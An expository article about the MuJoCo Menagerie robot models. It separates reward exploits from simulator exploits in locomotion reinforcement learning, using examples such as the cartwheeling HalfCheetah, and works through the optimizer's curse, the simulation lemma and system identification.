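# Realistic Robot Models in MuJoCo Menagerie and Whether They Reduce Simulator Exploitation

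## Toy bodies and realistic bodies in MuJoCo

MuJoCo Menagerie is a public collection of simulated robots, nearly all modeled on real machines. The models run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how bodies move when forces act on them. Researchers use MuJoCo to train robot controllers by trial and error, since a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without breaking. For years, much of that training used far simpler bodies, such as Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, which don't match any real machine. Controllers trained on these bodies often earn high scores by moving in ways that no real robot could. Whether realistic bodies prevent this depends on what the engine computes and what the learning algorithm is searching for.

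### What the engine computes

MuJoCo stands for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact. Roboti LLC first developed it. Google DeepMind acquired MuJoCo in October 2021, made it free to use, and published the source code in May 2022, according to Google DeepMind's *Overview*.

The engine advances time in small steps. Each step starts with the robot's state, mainly the position and velocity of every joint, and a control signal for every motor. Google DeepMind's *Simulation* chapter divides the step into forward dynamics, which computes the accelerations, and then integration, which uses them to update the velocities and positions. In forward dynamics, the engine first uses the joint positions to compute where each part of the robot is, which shapes touch, and how strongly the robot's mass resists motion at each joint. From the velocities, it computes damping and the forces that arise when linked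 parts swing around one another. It then adds the motor forces and solves for the contact forces that keep solid objects apart.

MuJoCo's simulation is approximate. It treats contacts as slightly soft, so a foot under load can slip gradually, and a long time step makes the simulation faster but less stable.

A model file in MJCF, MuJoCo's XML format, describes the robot as a set of nested bodies, which are rigid parts with mass and inertia. Joints let a body move relative to its parent; a body without a joint is welded to its parent. Geoms are shapes attached to the bodies, used for collisions and drawing. Actuators turn control signals into forces. The file can also set friction, damping, joint limits and the time step.

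Authors can leave most of this out. Google DeepMind's introductory example contains little more than a floor and a box measuring 20 by 40 by 60 centimetres, which falls when the simulation starts. The file doesn't specify the box's mass, so MuJoCo calculates it from the shape, using the density of water by default, and gets 48 kilograms. MuJoCo solves the equations of motion for whatever machine a file describes, even one that nobody could build, so a file of defaults and rough guesses can run as smoothly as a file of measured values.

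### Searching for a high return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Its product is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. After each command the simulated task issues a number, the reward, and the total over an episode is the return. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, write the objective as an expected sum:

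η(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The algorithm's only task is to find a π that makes η large.

Most of the algorithms that Duan and colleagues compared work in rounds. The computer runs a batch of episodes under the current policy, with some randomness in the commands, and records every state, action and reward. It then adjusts the policy and runs another batch. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain the adjustment in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. For each action, the algorithm estimates an "advantage", which is how much more total reward follows that action than follows the policy's usual behaviour from the same state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely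 and the others less likely. The policies in that paper were neural networks with more than 10,000 adjustable numbers each, and the simulated two-legged robots needed the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time to learn.

The algorithm receives only states, actions and rewards, and it favours whatever has raised the return, whether or not that involves walking. Duan and colleagues report that early in training, policies for their running tasks could get stuck standing still or diving slowly forward. The tasks penalised falls and large motor commands, so small changes to either behaviour lowered the score. Both are poor solutions, but a real robot could do either, so they do not depend on errors in the simulated physics.

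### The Gym bodies

OpenAI released Gym in 2016. The accompanying paper, *OpenAI Gym* (2016), presents it as a convenient collection of benchmark tasks for comparing learning algorithms, with a website where users posted their scores. Several of the tasks put a simple jointed body into MuJoCo and reward it for moving. They caught on quickly. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which introduced a rival set of tasks, calls Gym's continuous-control tasks the "de-facto benchmark" in the field. The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which has eleven MuJoCo environments, including Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid.

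The bodies come from various earlier research projects. Duan and colleagues trace the one-legged Hopper to work from 1984 and 2011, the HalfCheetah to a 2007 paper by Wawrzyński, and the Humanoid to a 2012 paper by Tassa and others. The Ant comes from a 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, who wanted a hard test for a new algorithm and had no particular robot in mind.

The reward for the Ant shows how such a task works in detail. Farama Foundation's *Ant* page describes a torso on four two-part legs, with a motor at each of eight hinges. The whole body stands 75 centimetres tall and weighs 911 grams. After every action the Ant receives:

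reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.5 × (sum of squared motor commands) − 0.0005 × (sum of squared contact forces)

Speed is in metres per second, and each motor command lies between −1 and 1. The first term is a bonus for staying "healthy", which means keeping the centre of the torso between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground. The episode ends if the torso leaves that range, and otherwise runs for 1,000 actions, or 50 simulated seconds.

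Under this formula, an Ant that stands still for the whole episode collects a return of about 1,000. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 6,000, which an Ant that survives to the end can reach only by averaging more than 5 metres per second. Running all eight motors at full command subtracts 4 points per action, which is a serious deterrent, but the contact penalty is too small to be one. The environment limits each of 78 force components to between −1 and 1 before squaring them, so even the most violent impact subtracts at most 0.039 points, which moving 4 centimetres per second faster would offset. The bonus for staying upright depends only on the Ant's height, not its orientation.

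Other bodies have different reward weights. On Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, the reward includes a healthy bonus of 5 per action and 1.25 times forward speed, so staying up earns as much as running at 4 metres per second. The HalfCheetah, a flat body confined to a vertical plane, is an exception. In Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* specification, the reward is forward speed minus a small control cost, with no bonus for posture. The episode never ends early, so a HalfCheetah that lands on its back loses only the speed it would have had on its feet.

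The Farama Foundation, which maintains the environments, wrote when announcing version 5 that the models date from around 2012 and "are not realistic relative to actual robot systems." It added that every release since version 1 had kept the same unrealistic models while improving the software around them. (The Ant is somewhat newer, from 2015.) Version 5 also fixed one body whose left foot had about twice the friction of its right. The Humanoid model changed slightly during the Gym years, and the foundation warns that training results from before and after that change are not comparable.

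That warning helps to explain why these bodies are still in use. The foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used these environments, and scores on a new body would not be comparable with the old ones. Comparing algorithms also doesn't require a robot that could be built. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the current library, attributes the popularity of the MuJoCo tasks to their high dimensionality, their non-linear dynamics and the precise control they demand. It calls them more realistic than the library's simpler environments, such as a pole balanced on a cart. The unrealistic bodies become a problem when someone treats a high return as evidence of what a robot could do.

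### Menagerie

Google DeepMind introduced Menagerie in September 2022, alongside MuJoCo 2.2.2. Weights & Biases' *DeepMind Releases MuJoCo Menagerie, Collection Of Simulated Robots For MuJoCo* reports that it held eight robots at launch. According to the project's introduction, Menagerie was created because a simulator is "only as good as the model it is simulating", and MuJoCo's many modelling options make it easy to build a bad model. Google DeepMind curates the collection and credits Kevin Zakka with most of the work of making it public.

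Zakka later devoted a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *From Simulation to Reality* (2026), to the project. Zakka writes that no curated source of MJCF models existed before 2022. A researcher who needed a particular robot would search GitHub for someone else's file, often check it only briefly against the hardware, and hope that the licence allowed its use. Another laboratory trying to reproduce the result might find a different file for the same robot. An inaccurate model could spread through a group's code and affect everything that depended on it "without leaving obvious traces."

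Menagerie's main safeguard is a requirement that the geometry of every model trace to an official source, either the manufacturer's design files or a robot description that the manufacturer publishes. According to Zakka, this means that when somebody finds an error, the maintainers can locate it and correct it at the source, where otherwise each user might have compensated with private adjustments. The rule covers only geometry, but a robot's motion also depends on friction, motor behaviour and delays, for which the manufacturer's drawings are little help.

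Each Menagerie model also has a README that explains how the model was generated, which hardware revision it represents and what its known limitations are. A central log lists later changes. Users can choose the exact version they load, so others can repeat an experiment on the same body. The Gym bodies are also stable, because they have barely changed in a decade. Menagerie's models are meant to improve, so results need to be reported with the version number.

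The collection has grown from eight robots to 65 models by Zakka's count in 2026. There are 22 manipulator arms, including the Franka Panda and the Universal Robots UR5e, and 12 humanoids, including Unitree's G1 and H1. Nine more are quadrupeds and bipeds, such as Boston Dynamics' Spot and the ANYmal series, and eight are hands and grippers. The rest are six mobile manipulators (arms on moving bases), two drones, one two-armed platform and five educational or biological models, including a fruit fly. The quadrupeds and humanoids matter most for comparison with the Gym bodies because they have the same basic task of moving across the floor.

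Some manufacturers, including Franka, Flexiv, I2RT and PAL Robotics, now contribute and maintain models directly in the repository, and they have the best access to the hardware. Outside groups build on the models. In *Open-Source Reinforcement Learning Environments Implemented in MuJoCo with Franka Manipulator*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) used Menagerie's Panda arm for pushing, sliding, and pick-and-place tasks. They trained three learning algorithms on the tasks and present this as a check on the simulation's fidelity. Successful training shows that an algorithm can learn the simulated task, but it cannot show that the simulated arm moves as the physical one would under the same commands, which is the kind of fidelity that matters for a real robot.

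Zakka reports that by early 2026 the repository had about 3,400 stars on GitHub and 66 published works had cited it. Three other simulation packages, Drake, Newton and Isaac Lab, had added support for MJCF files, which Zakka attributes partly to the existence of a large, well-kept collection in that format. The thesis also calls Menagerie the default source of models for most robotics research in MuJoCo, but Zakka is the project's lead author, and 66 citations is a modest number compared with the literature on the Gym bodies. Menagerie's popularity is evidence that its models are useful and easy to load, but it is weak evidence that they closely match the hardware.

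Zakka describes the Menagerie models as nominal, meaning that their masses come from the manufacturer's design files and they do not reproduce the worn joints or replaced parts of a particular laboratory robot. Google DeepMind has graded individual models from A+ down to C. So "realistic" here means that a model has the shape and intended construction of a real machine, though its motion may still differ.

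Zakka's thesis contains the observation that an error in a model's masses, joints, motors or collision shapes "changes the dynamics the policy learns to exploit." On this description, a policy exploits its dynamics whether or not the model contains an error. Correcting the body changes what there is to exploit, but the algorithm still searches for return in the same way. With a realistic body, does the optimiser still find degenerate behaviour, meaning behaviour that earns a high return without doing what the designer wanted?

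## What it means to exploit the dynamics

A more accurate robot model can only prevent degenerate behaviour that depends on an error in the simulation. It can't fix a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour. Judging whether a more accurate model helps requires separating these two problems, which discussions of strange simulated gaits often conflate. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the paper behind one of the best-known examples, defines exploitation in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* as a solution to a task that has unintended behaviour, which covers both.

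### Simulator exploits and reward exploits

A simulator exploit is degenerate behaviour whose return depends on an error in the engine or in the robot model. In an engine error, MuJoCo miscalculates how the modelled robot would move, perhaps because its soft contacts let a foot slip or because the time step is too long for a fast collision. In a model error, the model file misdescribes the robot, for example by giving it stronger motors or lighter legs than the real one has. The engine may then solve its equations correctly and still produce motion that the real robot can't match.

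A reward exploit is a physically possible behaviour that scores well because the reward omits something, so it can occur even when the simulator has no errors. If the reward depends only on forward speed, a robot that drags itself along on its side can score well both in simulation and on a real floor.

A reward exploit would earn about the same return on the real robot as in simulation, however strange the gait, and a more accurate simulator would still reproduce it. If the return would collapse on hardware, the behaviour is a simulator exploit. Some behaviour is a mixture of the two. For example, a crawl might work on the real robot but at half the simulated speed, in which case half of its return came from simulation error.

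To separate engine errors from model errors, we need a further comparison, such as running the same policy on the same body with a shorter time step. Any return lost with the shorter step came from the engine's numerical error. The remaining return could still come from an incorrect mass or motor in the robot model, or from an approximation such as soft contact that a shorter time step doesn't remove.

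### The cartwheeling HalfCheetah

The HalfCheetah's reward ignores posture, and according to *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020), the body tends to turn upside down as its speed increases. In response, the researchers gave the body's tilt more weight in the reward and ended the episode once the tilt passed 90 degrees in either direction.

*FlowOpt Policy* (2026) uses the unmodified Gym body with a similar change to the objective. It subtracts three times the square of the pitch angle from the forward speed, with a further penalty if the torso sinks too low. A HalfCheetah flat on its back, at a pitch of π radians, would have to travel at about 30 metres per second to offset the pitch penalty. Both projects changed the reward but not the body. That fits the test, since a real machine could also slide on its back, though perhaps not as fast.

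*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) reported the most extreme HalfCheetah result. It used PETS, an algorithm that trains neural networks to predict the body's motion, tries out many sequences of actions on those networks, and carries out the most promising one in MuJoCo. PETS has many settings, such as the learning rate and how far ahead it plans, and the researchers automated the search for good ones. One of their methods trains a population of agents together and regularly replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best.

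The best settings raised the final return about tenfold over settings an expert had tuned by hand. Some agents had learned to cartwheel continuously, which made them much faster than running did. The top five agents in one search averaged a return of around 50,000. Over an episode of 1,000 actions, that implies an average speed of about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. At the default time step of 0.01 seconds, a body at that speed moves half a metre between physics calculations.

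Some runs went so fast that the simulation failed with a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language account of the work, includes a sample warning of an infinite or huge acceleration about 40 seconds into an episode.

The cartwheel starts as a fall, so finding this exploit required keeping agents that had temporarily got worse. The team also tried a version of the population method that returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped sharply. This version kept discarding agents that stumbled, and its agents learned a fast run instead. Most scored around 10,000 when the search covered the planner's settings.

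By this test, the gait itself is a reward exploit, because a machine of roughly this shape could turn cartwheels and the reward doesn't discourage them. The overflow is an engine error, because no physical machine can reach an infinite acceleration. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a bug that lets forward speed grow without limit. Most of the 50,000 falls between these two cases, and rerunning the simulation with a shorter time step would show how much of it depends on the engine.

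### Odd gaits on the Humanoid

The Humanoid's strange gaits came from a much simpler algorithm. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used policies that multiply the robot's state by a table of numbers. Their algorithm makes small random changes to those numbers, compares the returns, and moves the numbers in the directions that gave higher returns. It reached average returns above 11,500 on the Humanoid, the highest reported at the time.

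The method needed little computation, so the training could be repeated with 100 different random seeds, where most papers used three to six. Some seeds produced Humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. Training went slowly on these seeds, so a study with three seeds could easily have missed them.

In a blog post, Benjamin Recht (2018) showed four gaits that all scored above 6,000, the threshold researchers used for success. He wrote that none looked particularly realistic, and that even the best policy, which scored 11,600, had a "very goofy gait" that might not work in reality.

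A Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns nearly 5,000 points because of the bonus for staying up. Reaching 6,000 requires an average speed of only about 0.8 metres per second, a slow walk, and the reward doesn't depend on which way the body faces or how many legs it uses. Mania and colleagues found that the bonus led their algorithm to policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps, so they removed it during training. Standing still exploits the reward rather than the simulator's dynamics, since a real humanoid can do it too.

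The hopping and swirling are harder to classify. Recht partly blames the simulator. MuJoCo smooths contact forces to run fast, but the abrupt change in force when a foot lands is what makes walking difficult, so a policy that walks in MuJoCo may not walk on a robot. If Recht is right, the odd gaits are at least partly simulator exploits.

Other evidence points to the reward. In *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, Jackson and Channon changed only how the Humanoid task scored policies. One change reduced the penalty for large motor commands after a start-up period, and another penalised poor balance. Each change improved the gaits and doubled the median speed and distance. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) also traces unsatisfactory humanoid gaits to the task. The body has so many joints that it can satisfy a loosely specified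 reward in many ways, and the results varied widely between seeds.

People can hop on one leg and walk backwards, so these gaits are probably mostly reward exploits. Jackson and Channon's result doesn't rule out that smoothed contacts also contribute, because a better reward can keep a policy from exploiting a simulation error without removing the error.

### When there is no real machine

Nobody can settle these cases by running the policies on hardware, because no physical HalfCheetah or Gym Humanoid exists. "Model error" also has no meaning here, because the model files don't describe any particular machine. We can still ask how a machine built exactly to the file would behave under real physics, but that question covers only errors in the physics engine.

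Researchers sometimes use a second simulation as a stand-in for reality. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) imitates modelling error on the HalfCheetah by changing one parameter of the simulated dynamics, such as friction. Comparing the two versions can show whether a return depends on that parameter, but it can't expose errors that both versions share, including any in the physics engine.

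Whether the test is needed also depends on what the policy is for. Lambert points out that in purely digital tasks the simulation is the real target. It is also the real target for someone who only wants a high benchmark score, who would count a cartwheel at 180 kilometres per hour as a success.

A Menagerie model represents a real robot, so the test can be run on hardware. A laboratory that owns a Unitree G1, for example, can run the policy on it and compare the returns with those from simulation. This is still difficult in practice because the laboratory has to measure forward speed and contact forces with real sensors, its robot will differ slightly from other G1s, and it may be reluctant to try a violent gait that could break the robot.

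### How selection widens the gap

Write J_sim(π) for the expected return of a policy π in simulation, and J_real(π) for its expected return on the real machine under the same reward. The gap is:

Δ(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

A degenerate policy with a gap near zero is a reward exploit, and one with a large positive gap is a simulator exploit.

Training looks for the policy with the highest simulated return. Call that policy π̂, and let π* be the policy that would do best on the real machine. Since π̂ is the winner in simulation, J_sim(π̂) is at least J_sim(π*). Replacing each J_sim with J_real + Δ and rearranging gives:

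Δ(π̂) − Δ(π*) ≥ J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) ≥ 0

The gap between a policy's performance in simulation and its real performance, measured as simulated minus real, is therefore at least as large for the policy the simulation selects as for the truly best policy. The difference between the two gaps is at least the real performance lost by choosing the wrong policy. This holds for any simulator, but the gap need not be positive, because a simulator with too much friction in every joint might underrate every gait.

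Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result for errors that are random. In their set-up, the true masses, friction coefficients and delays are unknown. The computer draws n plausible sets of values, scores each policy by its average return over the n simulations, and picks the policy with the best average. Let Ĵₙ(π) be that average and J(π) the policy's expected return over all plausible values. Then:

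E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] ≥ max J(π)

The highest score in a list is at least as high as the score of any particular policy on the list. Averaged over many draws, the winning score must therefore be at least as high as the true value of the best policy. So the winning score is too optimistic on average, even if the simulator is as likely to underrate a given policy as to overrate it. Muratore and colleagues call the excess the simulation optimization bias. They also show that the expected winning score falls or stays the same as n grows, which is one argument for training on many varied simulations.

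The same effect appears wherever people choose the option with the best estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) described it for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

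The same calculation applies to robots. Suppose several gaits would all earn the same return on the real machine, and the simulator's errors in estimating those returns are independent and normal with standard deviation s. The table shows the average amount by which the simulator overestimates the return of the gait that scores highest in simulation, before and after an improvement in fidelity halves the errors.

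| Gaits compared | Overrating of the winner | Overrating with errors halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s | 0.42s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.77s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 1.25s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 1.62s |

If every gait is really worth 3,000 and s is 400, the best of 10 gaits scores about 3,620 in simulation. A better robot model that reduces s to 200 lowers that score to about 3,310. But if the researchers also use a faster computer to search 1,000 gaits, the best one scores about 3,650, slightly more than with the original model and the smaller search. The 2021 HalfCheetah result came from a similarly expanded search, since the team searched over settings as well as actions.

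In real training, two things make the bias smaller than the table suggests. Gaits are rarely equally good, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Similar gaits also share the same errors, so 1,000 policies may amount to only a few dozen independent attempts. But simulation errors need not follow a normal distribution. The cartwheeling HalfCheetah scored about five times as much as the fast runners. If a few gaits have enormous errors while most have small ones, a wider search matters more because it is more likely to find one of them.

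### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, limits how large the gap can be. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002. The version in Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compares two worlds, such as a simulator and reality, that have the same states and actions. It makes four assumptions:

- Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
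- The same policy runs in both worlds.
- From every state, the rewards in the two worlds differ by at most ε_R.
- From every state, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε_T, summed over all possible next states.

With a discount γ, the lemma guarantees that:

|gap| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The squared term in the denominator makes this guarantee very weak for long tasks. At a discount of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. If the rewards match exactly and the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (an ε_T of 0.02), the lemma limits the gap to 99, barely below that maximum. If the simulator misplaces 5%, the limit is 495, nearly five times the maximum.

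Lobel and Parr trace this looseness to the standard proof, which allows a fresh error at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They keep track of how much the two worlds still overlap after each step, and obtain a better formula:

|gap| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the simulator that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the limit falls from 99 to about 50. No formula based on these assumptions can give a lower limit, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. In their case, a policy earns 1 point per step forever in one world, but in the other it has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state where it earns nothing and can't leave. A robot that stays upright in simulation, but on hardware has a 1% chance per step of falling and not getting up, would show this gap.

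A policy that is optimal in the simulator can also fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the limit. Guaranteeing a gap below 10 at this discount would require a simulator that misplaces no more than about 0.1% of the probability per step.

The lemma has another problem when applied to physics engines. MuJoCo predicts a single next state, not a probability distribution. If the prediction is wrong by even a thousandth of a millimetre, the predicted and true states don't overlap, and ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. The improved limit is then 99 out of 100, however small the error is. Lobel and Parr point to related work that handles this by assuming smooth dynamics, in which nearby states lead to nearby results. Walking fits that assumption poorly, since a foot that just catches a step and one that just clears it lead to very different results.

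Greater fidelity lowers the limit on the gap, but the gap itself may not shrink. The guarantee also requires small errors from every state. A simulator that is accurate for ordinary walking doesn't meet this condition if training can lead the policy into states that nobody has checked.

### A simulator that rarely predicted a fall

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows this happening in a simulator for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator, called the Robotic World Model, is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and motor commands. A policy can train entirely on these predictions, in what Singh calls imagined episodes. Singh rebuilt the network, trained it on the 200 seconds of simulated walking that its developers had released, and trained policies inside it. Each policy then ran for 80 episodes in a MuJoCo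 model of the ANYmal D that Singh had built by hand from the manufacturer's robot description.

Policies from three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes, although at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes had ended in a fall. Their imagined returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' released version of the network had an imagined return of only 2.07 but fell in just 10% of the MuJoCo episodes, so choosing the policy with the highest imagined return would have meant choosing one that fell in every MuJoCo episode.

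The cause was largely the data. The recording showed one trotting gait and contained no falls for the network to learn from. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true motion leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' reference policy. Singh calls this model exploitation, meaning that training finds the region where the simulator's errors favour the policy.

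In this audit, Singh used MuJoCo in place of the real robot and tested nothing on hardware. The reference policy fell in only 1 of the 80 MuJoCo episodes, so the physics model was at least good enough for a competent policy to walk in. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to Menagerie, because a physics engine computes falls from gravity and contact without needing examples of them. A Menagerie model can still misrepresent friction or motor strength in motions that nobody has compared with the real robot.

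The audit also produced behaviour that would count as a reward exploit under the test. Singh trained policies in heavily compressed copies of the released network, and those trained in the two most damaged copies learned to stand still and ignore every command. They never fell in MuJoCo, and their returns there ranked third and fourth among nine simulators. Singh then introduced a separate walking score, on which a policy that stands still earns almost nothing.

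Better predictions did not reliably produce better policies. Singh made 18 copies of the released network and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained with 13 of them failed to walk. Only two were also more accurate 100 steps ahead, the length of the imagined runs used to train the policies. Singh measured all of these errors on recordings of a policy that already walked well, but the policies in training strayed from that kind of motion.

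## How accurate the Menagerie models are

People call a robot model realistic for at least four reasons. The model may look like the robot. It may load and run without becoming unstable. Its masses, friction and motor values may be plausible for a machine of that design. Or it may move as the real robot does when given the same commands. Simulator exploitation depends mostly on this last kind of realism, which is also the hardest to achieve because it requires a real robot and measurements of its motion.

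### Looks, stability and plausible values

A model's appearance is a poor guide to its physics, because it could look exactly like the robot on screen and still have legs of the wrong weight. According to Zakka, Menagerie files contain two sets of shapes, and the engine does not use the manufacturer's detailed meshes to compute contact.

A stable simulation is also weak evidence that a model is accurate, since some values help a simulation run smoothly even if they don't match the robot. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025) used a motor model without friction or damping for comparison. They gave it a small armature, which is the inertia of the motor's rotor as felt at the joint, and chose the value to stop the model oscillating rather than measuring it on the motor.

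MuJoCo sets joint friction, damping and armature to zero if the model file omits them, so Menagerie's conventions require authors to fill in joint and motor values explicitly. In Zakka's experience, manufacturers' figures are usually accurate for dimensions, less accurate for masses, especially those of small parts, and "rarely useful" for friction and damping. A nominal model can therefore have the right dimensions and roughly the right mass but joints that turn far too freely.

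### The grades

The 2024 README of Google DeepMind's *Menagerie* graded 30 models on a scale that roughly follows these distinctions.

| Grade | Meaning | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | Values come from proper system identification | 1 | Robotis OP3 |
| A | Values are realistic, but without proper identification | 8 | ANYmal B, ALOHA 2 |
| B | Stable, but some values are unrealistic | 14 | Unitree Go1, Go2, H1 and G1; Franka Panda |
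| C | Stable only under some conditions | 7 | Cassie, UR10e |

Google DeepMind gave 21 of the 30 models a grade of B or C. Of the 11 legged robots, only the small OP3 humanoid got an A+. Three quadrupeds got an A, the two-legged Cassie got a C, and the other six, including both Unitree humanoids, got a B. The ANYmal C ranked one grade below the ANYmal B, another version of the same robot.

The letter grades give limited information about a model's accuracy. A B doesn't identify which values are unrealistic, which matters because a policy might exploit an overpowered motor but gain nothing from a slightly heavy head. An A requires no measurement of a robot. None of the grades comes with an error in degrees or newton metres, so researchers can't use them to estimate how far the simulated and real robots would drift apart.

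Google DeepMind later dropped the grades from its lists of models. A 2025 copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms' *mujoco_menagerie* page keeps the definitions but postpones the grading until "a proper system identification toolbox is created". MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) lists that toolbox as released with version 3.5.0 on 12 February 2026. The README still postponed the grading in May 2026, but readers can check the official repository for newer grades. The 2024 grades still show how the maintainers rated their own work, though some of the models may have changed since.

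### How system identification works

System identification fits a model's parameters to recorded motion of the real robot. In the new toolbox, mujoco.sysid, which Zakka's thesis describes, the user supplies a model file and chooses which parameters to fit, while the rest stay fixed. The fitted parameters can include the mass, centre of mass and inertia of each link, the friction in each joint, the gains and armature of each motor, and the delay of each sensor.

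The user then designs a motion that should reveal the unknown values, checks in simulation that it's safe, and runs it on the robot while recording sensor data. The motion should make the joints lag behind their commands, because a stiff controller that moves each joint straight to its target hides the effects of friction and inertia. Zakka therefore recommends low gains, heavier loads or faster movements.

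With the recording in hand, the toolbox runs the same commands through the simulator and compares the results. It looks for the parameters θ that solve:

minimise ½ ‖ȳ(θ) − y‖², with θ_min ≤ θ ≤ θ_max

Here y is the list of recorded sensor readings, ȳ(θ) is the simulator's prediction of them, and the residual r is the difference between the two. By default, the toolbox scales each sensor's errors by the overall size of its readings, so that sensors with large readings don't dominate the fit. It can also cut a long recording into short pieces and restart the simulation from the robot's estimated state at the beginning of each, which keeps small errors from building up.

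The bounds θ_min and θ_max keep the search within physically reasonable values, for instance by ruling out negative masses. If a parameter ends up at its bound, the recording may not contain enough information to determine it, or the model may lack some effect that the robot has.

To improve its current estimate, the toolbox measures how each parameter affects the predictions. It increases one parameter slightly, reruns the simulation and records how every predicted reading changes, then does the same for the next parameter. These finite differences form a matrix J, with one column per parameter. A fit with 20 unknown parameters needs 20 reruns for each improvement, but they're independent and can run in parallel.

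The toolbox then applies the Gauss-Newton update:

Δθ = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀr

At each step, the toolbox treats the effect of each parameter as linear and solves for the changes that would best cancel the residual. Suppose the simulated arm needs 5 newton metres to hold up a link, but the robot's recorded torque is 6. If adding 0.1 kilograms to the link raises the simulated torque by 0.25, the update adds 0.4 kilograms. One step is enough because holding torque is proportional to mass. The effects of friction and delay are less simple, so the toolbox repeats the process until the fit stops improving.

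Zakka considers the confidence intervals the toolbox's main technical contribution. The torque needed to hold a link depends on its mass multiplied by the horizontal distance from the joint to its centre of mass. If the recording contains only one static pose, a heavy link with its centre of mass near the joint fits exactly as well as a light one with its centre of mass farther away. The matrix JᵀJ is then nearly flat in one direction, so the two parameters can change together without affecting the predictions. A naive calculation can still produce narrow confidence intervals. The toolbox searches for flat directions and gives every parameter involved an extremely wide or infinite interval, so the user can see that the data did not determine it.

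These intervals assume that the model has the right structure. In the holding-torque example, the fit would add the same 0.4 kilograms if the link's mass were already right but the motor's torque readings were a fifth too high. With enough data, the interval around the wrong mass could be narrow. Zakka acknowledges that the toolbox has no method for recognising effects the model leaves out.

### The YAM arm

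Zakka tested the toolbox on I2RT's YAM, a low-cost arm with six joints. The YAM has no torque sensors, so it estimates torque from its motor current.

For the recording, each joint followed a chirp, a wave whose frequency rose from 0.01 to 3 cycles per second. The fit covered the link masses and centres of mass, joint friction, sensor delays and armature. Zakka then compared the nominal and identified models on a different motion, in which the arm moved between random points. The largest error in predicted torque, averaged over five joints, fell by about a third, from 0.112 to 0.074 newton metres, although the error for the fifth joint rose very slightly.

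A second test used the model to control the robot. Zakka moved the arm to 50 random poses and held each for two seconds with feedback torque, which corrects any movement away from the pose, plus a constant torque calculated from the model to cancel gravity. Zakka then switched off the feedback and measured how far the arm drifted. The table shows the average drift of the end effector (the tip of the arm, where the gripper sits) and of the two joints that moved most under the nominal model.

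| Source of the gravity torques | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | End effector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 38° | 30° | 0.444 m |
| Nominal model, torques multiplied by 1.3 | 0.15° | 0.015° | 1.7 mm |
| Identified model | 0.03° | 0.011° | 0.41 mm |

The nominal model let the arm sink by nearly half a metre, a large error for a model built from the manufacturer's own design files. Identification reduced this drift about a thousandfold. But the robot's designers had already found, using external measuring equipment, that multiplying every torque by 1.3 made the arm hold its pose, and this correction alone removed more than 99% of the drift. The identified model drifted a quarter as much as the hand-scaled one. That advantage probably comes from a few difficult poses, because the spread in drift was larger than the average for both models. On the other three joints with reported figures, the hand-scaled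 model did slightly better.

The drift shrank far more than the torque errors did, probably because drift isn't proportional to torque error. Without feedback, an arm keeps moving for as long as gravity outweighs the compensating torque and joint friction combined. A moderate torque error can let the arm fall a long way, but friction holds it in place if the error is small enough.

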